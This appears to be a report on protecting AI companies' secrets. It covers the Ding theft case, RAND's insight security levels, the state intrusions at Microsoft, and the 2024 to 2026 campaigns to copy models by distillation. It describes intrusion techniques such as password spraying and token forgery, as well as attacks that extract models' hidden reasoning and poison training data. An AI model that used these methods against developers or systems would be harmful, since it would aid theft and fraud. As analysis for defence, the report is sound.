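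Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, though the indictment describes such a deal with an affiliated company. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

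So far, the courts have found that Ding stole the secrets, but that prosecutors failed to prove he did it for the Chinese state. Nobody has publicly shown that the state received the files. This is only mildly reassuring for Google, because the Chinese government could have asked Zhisuan for them.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

The roughly 2,000 pages in the case would be about 6 megabytes as plain text, assuming 3,000 characters a page. A one-terabyte file of model weights is more than 160,000 times as large. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to make copying that file take months would still let Ding's documents out within minutes.

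Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge how exposed an insight is by its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the way a product behaves. The information in Ding's documents was exposed because many people needed it, since engineers cannot write software for a machine without knowing how the machine works. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and let staff use the model without seeing the file, but staff have to know an idea to apply it.

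The best ideas can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call, according to participants in RAND's workshop. Such ideas are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months thanks to better methods.

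RAND does not count computing power or data as algorithmic insights, so its report may only partly cover the chip designs in Ding's case. The software for coordinating the chips fits better. Chip designs and software leak in much the same ways, so the report is still a fair guide to the case.

### What RAND's experts feared most

Ten specialists attended RAND's workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. They judged whether each grade of attacker could feasibly use each method of attack, and how well a company could defend against it. The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into scores out of five, then looked for levels of defence that seemed too weak or too strong. These scores are informed opinion, like RAND's scores for model weights.

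The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are new:

- former employees who take what they know elsewhere
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

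Five of the six depend on a person being able to see, hear or remember an idea. Participants consistently named human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from people, as the greatest threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates, but also careless talk at parties and conferences, which no software can prevent. The experts thought even amateurs could use some routes, including social engineering, exposed passwords and former employees.

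### Five levels of protection for insights

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each of its five grades of attacker. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels and those for weights at the same level. A company may still protect its weights and insights at different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds | How the company divides information |
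|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; macros off by default; private copies of AI models for internal testing | No special arrangement |
| ISL2 | Disk encryption; security training; exit procedures for departing staff | Teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Limits on copying text and capturing screens; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff; no personal devices for AI research | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement |
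| ISL4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; planted false information that helps to trace leaks | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from privileged users |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearance for staff; no remote work on insights; housing on site | Nobody works in two of the top compartments, and compartments buy their equipment through separate suppliers |

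Compartmentalisation provides more protection here than any other measure, and the experts agreed strongly that it was essential. It works even if a company does not know who is disloyal. If a foreign service places an agent in one compartment at ISL4, the agent can learn that compartment's secrets but should not be able to obtain the full set. Using separate suppliers applies the same principle to equipment, because a state may have tampered with one supply line but not the others.

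Compartmentalizing information can slow research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Somebody improving a training method may need to know how the chips communicate and how colleagues prepared the data. Stricter rules on sharing information prohibit more of these useful conversations. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secrets to another. At ISL4, RAND would forbid coding assistants that do not run locally.

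### Whether the top levels are worth the cost

ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice and cost little. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3, and from ISL4 the restrictions affect their private lives. Employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from fixed, approved places, and must take holidays so that others can notice irregularities while they are away.

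ISL5 rules out remote work on insights. It restricts travel further and may ban it for researchers. Staff may have to live on site. The company also needs isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, which can take years to build and approve. The company must not relax the rules even when a system is down. RAND doubts that companies could manage some of this without the government's help.

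Experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. Each group was judging from the attacks it knew, and the intelligence specialists had probably seen more attacks by states. They had also worked in organisations where such restrictions are normal. Advocates of strict security mostly granted that it hurt productivity, and critics mostly granted that weaker measures would not stop a state. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the lost productivity.

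Whether ISL5 is worth the delay it causes depends largely on how long a secret stays valuable. Suppose, to use an invented number, that ISL5 slowed a company's research by a fifth. After a year, the company would be nearly two and a half months behind. Accepting that delay makes no sense for a trick that rivals will discover within weeks. It might be reasonable for a method that would otherwise give a hostile state a lead of several years, or one that makes it much easier to build a weapon. Since few secrets are that important, a company could reserve ISL5 for those few and run the rest of its research at ISL3. But it would have to decide early which ideas need ISL5, before it knows how important they are.

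### Which level would have stopped Ding

ISL2 would not have stopped Ding, because it mainly keeps outsiders out and he had authorised access. ISL3 is the lowest level designed to stop insiders, and its protections closely match what he did. Limits on copying text could have stopped him from moving material from Google's files into Apple Notes, and restrictions on uploads to private accounts could have blocked the final transfer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour might also have flagged him for uploading hundreds of documents to his own account.

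Google already had some of these measures, including transfer logs and a team that looked for suspicious patterns. It seems to have lacked a rule that would have blocked the transfer, or a person who checked the record in time. A company that bought every product on the ISL3 list could fail in the same way.

Formal compartments would probably also have reduced the loss. Ding worked on GPU software, yet he took the TPU's internal specifications and designs for network cards. He may have needed some of that for his job, but it is hard to believe he needed all of it.

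A more determined thief could have bypassed ISL3 by photographing his screen at home, page by page. ISL4 makes this harder by banning outside devices from secure research areas, and its biometric checks would stop people from using someone else's badge to enter sensitive zones. Its rules on travel and relationships might also have revealed Ding's ties to Rongshu, if he had answered honestly or someone had checked his answers.

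None of the security levels would have stopped him from using what he remembered. An engineer with four years' experience of Google's data centres could have founded Zhisuan without copying any files, and California law voids most agreements that forbid employees to join or start a competitor. Without the files, he would have built a worse system and taken longer to do it, which may be the most that security can achieve against a departing expert.

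### Screening staff without judging them by nationality

Screening new staff, which RAND recommends starting at ISL3, would probably not have caught Ding. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and had worked for several other technology companies. The first job offer from China mentioned in the indictment came three years after Google hired him. The protections the Justice Department credits Google with, such as contracts, training and monitoring, mostly apply to people who already work there. Such measures have to continue as long as someone has access, because loyalties and finances change.

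A ban on hiring Chinese citizens would be illegal for an ordinary employer and would do more harm than good. It would have kept Ding out, but if a company employed 500 engineers from China and one of them was a thief, the ban would also have deprived it of 499 honest engineers. A foreign intelligence service could then bribe or blackmail an American instead.

The worry about unfair suspicion has some basis in past cases. In 2021 a federal judge acquitted Professor Anming Hu on every count, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) records. Hu had been charged under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against spying and technology theft. In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it had it involved another country, according to Law360. Chhabria still upheld Ding's theft convictions. He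 also rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*. But he suspected that nationality had influenced the decision to prosecute, and managers with less evidence could make the same mistake.

Supporters of tougher vetting can argue that foreign ties matter. A government can put pressure on relatives who live under its rule, and China runs programmes that pay researchers abroad to bring their knowledge home. This is a good reason to ask about ties, and a company can ask everyone. RAND frames its measures this way, around relationships, travel and conduct. Asking everyone the same questions would still burden immigrants more, because they have more foreign relatives to report and more reason to travel. An employee who expects to lose a project over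 an honest answer may also hide the contact, leaving the company knowing less than before.

Compartmentalisation eases this problem too. If only 40 people can reach the most sensitive methods, the company needs to put only those 40 through intrusive checks. With so few cases, it can examine each one properly and let people contest a refusal. For everyone else, it can rely on monitoring what happens to the files. Google could detect, without knowing where Ding was born, that he was sending its documents to a private account.

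## Two state intrusions at Microsoft and what they imply for an AI company

In 2023, state-backed hackers from China and then Russia broke into Microsoft's systems. These intrusions are the best-documented recent state operations against a company about as skilled and wealthy as a leading AI developer. Microsoft also hosts AI work, including OpenAI's. The Chinese group could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's hosted email service, and the Russian group read Microsoft executives' email and then got into some of the company's source code. There is no public evidence that either group took model weights.

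### Storm-0558 and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the fullest account of the attack. The Board was a panel of American officials and private experts that studied major hacks for the government. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State visited Beijing.

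Storm-0558 did not need anyone's password because it had a Microsoft signing key from 2016. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that other services accept as proof of who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021. But it still replaced consumer account keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no alarm to tell staff that a key was too old. A second mistake let the key open organisations' mailboxes as well as consumers'. As Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains, the mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a software library checked which kind of account a key was for.

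The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which went off several times on 16 June 2023. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that the hackers were forging tokens.

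### An unsolved theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, including a disloyal insider and a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 it published an apparent answer. Microsoft said a system that handled the key had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, which included the key by mistake. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 probably found it using an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. The security firm Wiz wrote at the time in its *Storm-0558 Update* that the explanation raised as many questions as it answered.

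Soon after publishing this explanation, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft still thought that, most likely, an operational error had let the key leave its secure system and the hackers had then reached it through the engineer's account.

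The evidence about the engineer is better. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and it looked at documents about how the company manages identities. Microsoft believes the group had earlier compromised a device belonging to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in April 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its own network, and the hackers used that access to get in. The approximate timing and the documents the group looked at are consistent with it stealing the key during this intrusion, but no direct evidence connects the two. No one outside the group knows whether it took other keys.

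### Midnight Blizzard and the test account

The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, also carried out the SolarWinds attack. The American and British governments say it is Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how it got in, starting in late November 2023:

1. The hackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, a technique called password spraying. They made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so that the traffic looked ordinary. One password worked, on an account in an old test environment that did not have multi-factor login.
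2. From there they took over an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate network.
3. They used it to give applications of their own permission to read mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 by examining logs of how programs had used its mail system. The group, Midnight Blizzard, had read a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams. It was initially looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself. On 19 January, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code or AI systems. It also told investors in a regulatory filing (Microsoft, 2024) that the incident had not materially affected its operations, which is unsurprising because copying mail does not disrupt the mail system.

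Microsoft (2024) reported in a March update that the group had been using information from the stolen mail to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the mail contained secrets, including ones customers had shared with Microsoft. The hackers had also increased some kinds of attack as much as tenfold in February. The update superseded an early statement of "no evidence", as also happened with Fireworks AI's bulletins in 2026. It did not mention AI systems, but that omission is no reason to think the hackers reached them.

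### Was it preventable?

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Midnight Blizzard attack was outside the Board's remit, but the Board cited it as a sign that Microsoft had not yet fixed its problems.

Much of the Board's case rests on what other cloud companies were already doing. Google records most of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can recognise a token it never issued. In Amazon's cloud service, the signature on each request authorises only one specific action, and Oracle gives each customer separate keys. The Board learned much of this from the companies themselves, which had an incentive to describe their own security favourably. It was also judging with hindsight, and every large company has some old system it means to replace. But the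 Board's judgement holds up without the comparison, because Microsoft had itself decided to retire the key by March 2021. Had it done so, the key would have been useless in 2023.

The Board showed that Microsoft could have prevented this attack, but Storm-0558 might still have found another way in. The group has been active since about 2000, and investigators have linked it to thefts from Google in 2009 and from the security company RSA in 2011. When Microsoft blocked the stolen key, the group switched almost immediately to phishing the same mailboxes.

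Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress that he accepted responsibility for every issue the Board raised (*Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, 2024). He also deflected some of the criticism at the hearing, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). He promised that security would be more important than even the company's work on AI (Semafor, 2024).

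### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft had started a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months. It moved the signing keys into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically, and moved the service that signs consumer tokens to machines that use confidential computing. It also required security logs to be kept for at least two years. These measures address the weaknesses that Microsoft suspects Storm-0558 exploited.

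Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) also reports measures relevant to the Midnight Blizzard attack. The company has removed 1.4 million unused applications, the paper says, and phishing-resistant multi-factor login now protects 99.97 percent of its user-device pairs. This coverage is impressive, but the Russians needed only one account. If Microsoft had, hypothetically, 500,000 such pairs, 150 would still lack that protection.

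The programme is also far from finished. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 5 of the programme's 28 objectives as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists 3 as having reached their target, 3 as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. If the total was still 28, the other 10 had reached none of these stages more than two and a half years after the programme began.

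All these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure how widely it has installed its defences, which is easier to count than how often those defences stop state hackers. Robert Joyce, a Board member, credited the company with significant effort (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on Paul Thurrott's site, was more critical, noting that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, as it had done for a security drive 22 years earlier. The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider prioritising security over new features for a while. An AI company racing its rivals would find that advice even harder to follow.

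### How long the intruders stayed

| What the intruders had | Time before discovery | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds' customers | About 14 months | Nevo's figure, for the campaign as a whole |
| The Affirmed Networks engineer's device | At least a year | Depends on Microsoft being right that the compromise came before April 2020 |
| Microsoft's signing key | About two years | A guess, which assumes that the theft took place in 2021 |
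| Government and other mailboxes | At least six weeks | Possibly longer, because standard logs went back only 30 days |
| Microsoft's test account, then its executives' mail | About seven weeks | Microsoft dates the entry only to "late November" |

The table leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, so state hackers may typically stay hidden for longer than it shows. There is little general evidence to compare with these cases. Infostart's *Erős jelszó?* (2026), which discusses Microsoft's latest annual threat report, says that intruders are hiding for longer every year, but it is describing criminals. An AI company would be wise to assume that a competent state group will go undetected in its network for weeks, and perhaps for more than a year.

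### Where the two groups fall on RAND's scale

Both operations look like OC4, RAND's grade for leading state-sponsored groups. This is an estimate, since the budgets and staffing are secret.

An ordinary criminal could easily have carried out Midnight Blizzard's first step. The group ranks higher because it then patiently disguised its traffic, used application permissions skilfully and kept renewing its attacks for months after Microsoft had found it. Storm-0558 belongs near the top of OC4. It understood Microsoft's identity system well enough to exploit a flaw that the company had missed, and it appears to have been interested in such systems for more than a decade.

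There is less reason to call either operation OC5, the grade for a top state's highest priorities. Storm-0558 used simpler infrastructure than it had in the past, and a single customer's alert exposed the operation. The main uncertainty is how the group stole the key. If the theft took a method that Microsoft has never thought of, the operation might deserve the higher grade, but a careless mistake by Microsoft would explain the theft just as well.

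An OC4 group can also use methods available to less capable attackers. Midnight Blizzard may have had a stock of zero-days, but it did not need one to get into Microsoft, which had left an account open to password guessing. Basic defences are therefore worth having even against states, because they force the attacker to use scarcer and more expensive tools.

### What carries over to an AI company

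Multi-factor login belongs to SL1, RAND's lowest security level. Microsoft used it widely, but not on that test account. An AI company could make the same mistake with an old research cluster or the laptops of a start-up it has just bought. The problem remains common. In its 2026 threat report, Microsoft blames "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). It also found active password spraying in 18.4 percent of intrusions that began with valid accounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

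Microsoft's failure to explain how the key was stolen is more worrying for a company that guards model weights, because without logs it might never know whether a model had been stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record all access to their keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. The same rule would suit weights, and it should be easy to follow if few people and programs read the files.

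An AI company is also less likely to get a warning from a customer. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because the hackers were in its own mailboxes and it had a log of who opened them. Nobody outside an AI company has a log of who reads its weights, except perhaps the cloud provider that stores them, so the company has to monitor access itself or pay someone else to do it.

Weights are easier to isolate than mail, because they can stay on a few servers, while every employee needs a mailbox that works from almost anywhere. This helps less if the same login system controls both, since a thief who can forge an employee's identity may be able to open whatever that employee can. It also helps less for the copies that serve customers, which have to sit in many data centres.

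The other advantage is the size of the weights. A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most, so a one-terabyte weight file is at least a hundred million times as large. The State Department's 60,000 emails would come to 6 gigabytes if they averaged 100 kilobytes each. But size alone won't stop a patient attacker. Storm-0558 had six weeks in some mailboxes, and in that time an attacker could copy a terabyte at about 280 kilobytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. The company has to detect a transfer that slow or set an outbound data limit low enough to prevent it.

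Neither advantage does much to protect algorithmic insights, which appear in the kinds of email and source code that Midnight Blizzard stole from Microsoft. A foreign intelligence service with seven weeks of access to the email of an AI company's senior researchers could learn the company's plans and many of its best ideas, and find a few passwords to use in its next attempt.

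## Copying models through their public interface: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's network by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the rival only needs the answers that the company sells.

American companies and agencies allege that Chinese developers have copied models through public interfaces on a huge scale since at least late 2024. There is fairly good evidence that some of them used fake accounts to harvest answers, but it is much less clear how much this helped them or whether it counts as theft.

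### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. A copier usually works as follows:

1. He gets access to the teacher, typically through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests.
2. He writes prompts that exercise the ability he wants, such as repairing faulty code, and sends thousands of variations.
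3. He collects the answers and discards the bad ones.
4. He trains the student, which is normally a capable model already, to give similar answers to the same prompts.

Distillation can use a small number of answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

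A copier can also have the teacher grade answers the student writes, then train the student by rewarding the answers that score well. The student can then train on problems the teacher never solved for it.

Someone copying a model this way doesn't need to break in, because they can send requests and pay for the answers like any other customer. OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products, but customers can still save the answers.

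### What a copy gains and what it misses

Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answers, such as writing code, using software tools or setting out an argument. It is a poor way to acquire broad knowledge, since the student learns only from answers to the questions the copier asks. It also doesn't show the copier how the developer built the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can get and how much computing power is available for training.

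Distillation also tends to lose the original model's safeguards. A copier who wants coding skills has no reason to collect examples of the teacher model refusing to help with a cyberattack, so the student model may learn to code without learning to refuse such requests.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are often the most useful material for someone training a copy of the model. On a hard mathematics problem, for example, the final answer gives the copy only one result to learn from, while the steps also show which approaches failed and how the original model corrected itself. Developers therefore often hide the steps from customers or show only a summary.

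OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study that tried to measure how much seeing a model's exact reasoning helps someone copy it. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a normal user sees, including summaries. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested and fell behind with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. That may be true, but the results also suggest that a patient copier can learn many of the same skills from the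 text every customer receives.

Hiding the reasoning has also proved difficult. In August 2026 a group including researchers from the University of Tübingen and the security company Snyk reported recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. All three companies changed their systems in response, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. In October the security firm Xint disclosed another flaw that had exposed hidden reasoning in OpenAI's models. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

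### Anthropic's accusations in February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks down the exchanges by company but mostly doesn't do so for the accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | What it was after |
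|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic said the companies got around this by buying access from resellers who ran large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

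Anthropic said it had traced each campaign "with high confidence" through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records, but Anthropic named specific methods and companies, which would have been risky if it were guessing. Other American developers described similar behaviour. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect its models' answers and get around its restrictions.

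### The American government joins in

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent a memo to federal agencies accusing foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked models into revealing proprietary information. He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

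The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

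The agencies did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered the distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it. The campaigns are therefore a different kind of threat from the intrusions at Microsoft, although the Chinese state can benefit from the distillation. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

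Some of the dates in the advisory don't seem to fit. The agencies say DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of that year. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, or got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so some of that copying may have been permitted. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

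### What the accused companies and China reply

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. American officials raised the issue with Chinese officials in Chengdu the same month. According to Mediafax's summary of a Reuters report, the Chinese side replied that distillation is an ordinary technique and that it was willing to act on proven theft.

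On 30 September OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators had not broken its encryption or entered a database. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had published no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

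Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that this campaign helped train Kimi K3, but most of what the operators extracted, if they succeeded at all, came too late for that release. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked, and request volume was low in the first half of the month.

Some evidence about K3 comes from outside the American companies. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in August also gave open models the first few words of that reasoning for 90 questions and compared how the models continued. For some prompts, Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one did not resemble Claude in this way. The researchers warned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could, for example, have picked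 up the style from Claude or GPT text found elsewhere, though the contrast with the other models makes coincidence less likely.

### Defences, and who else pays for them

To stop copying, a company has to recognise copiers among its customers, and it can start by checking customers' identities. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. Students and small firms also use these accounts, and they may have fewer documents to show and less time to wait. Resellers can get around these checks by paying real people to sign up.

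Companies can identify copiers more reliably by their patterns of use than by their names. A harvesting program may run day and night, which a person can't do. The agencies also advise companies to look for new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use, and for groups of accounts that behave alike. An honest business that processes documents overnight could show much the same patterns.

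Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent customers when copiers are rare. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to copiers. If its detector flags 95 percent of those accounts and 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 9,500 copiers' accounts and 9,900 innocent customers' accounts. OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of those were mistakes.

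A flagged customer who is banned at least knows it and can complain. But the agencies also suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, or switch them to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A real copier then wastes money on poor training data, but an honest programmer flagged by mistake would get worse code without knowing why, and a researcher testing the model's safety might publish false results. Companies should use these secret measures only in confirmed cases, and block or question the other flagged customers.

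Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for every customer to spot mistakes, because they can't see how the model reached its answer. Hiding it also seems to be getting more effective at stopping attackers. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.2 percent of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to the 16,000 requests in July, about 8,600 would have succeeded against the older defences and 32 against the newer ones. The new system ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if a user rewrites an earlier message. Real attackers may find methods that OpenAI didn't test, and the new system doesn't protect ordinary answers.

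Companies can detect more copying by sharing information, because copiers spread their requests over several developers and cloud services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University (2026). But if one company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer could lose access to the other companies' models too. Shared records should therefore cover the accounts and payment methods of confirmed copiers and exclude what ordinary customers ask.

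Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the data harvested in these attacks by about 90 to 99 percent, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Anthropic can only count the harvesting it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller. The same cut to a campaign like MiniMax's would still leave between 130,000 and 1.3 million exchanges. DeepSeek's entire reported campaign against Claude involved only slightly more than 130,000.

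### Theft or competition?

Critics who call distillation theft point to the fake accounts, the broken contracts and the evasion of bans on Chinese customers. Its defenders call it competition and reply that the copiers paid for the answers, that developers everywhere distil models, and that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Several of those companies face lawsuits over it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai say the US government has turned a common industry technique into a security issue. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also defended distillation in August as an important principle of open-source AI.

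The law on distillation is unsettled. Just Security's article argues for sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but concedes that whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is a novel question. A company would struggle to argue that something it sends to millions of customers is secret. Charges of unauthorised access might fit better, because the copiers used false credentials, but prosecutors could rarely get anyone from China into an American court. According to KEYT, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not theft.

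Judging the methods separately makes more sense than looking for one word to cover them all. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is fraud, whatever the copier does with the answers. Extracting reasoning that a company has encrypted is close to stealing a secret. Training a model on answers bought openly looks much more like a breach of contract, and American companies that rely on generous rules for their own training data are in a weak position to call it theft. That does not excuse the fraud, and a government may still have good security reasons to stop all three.

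### How much of China's progress it explains

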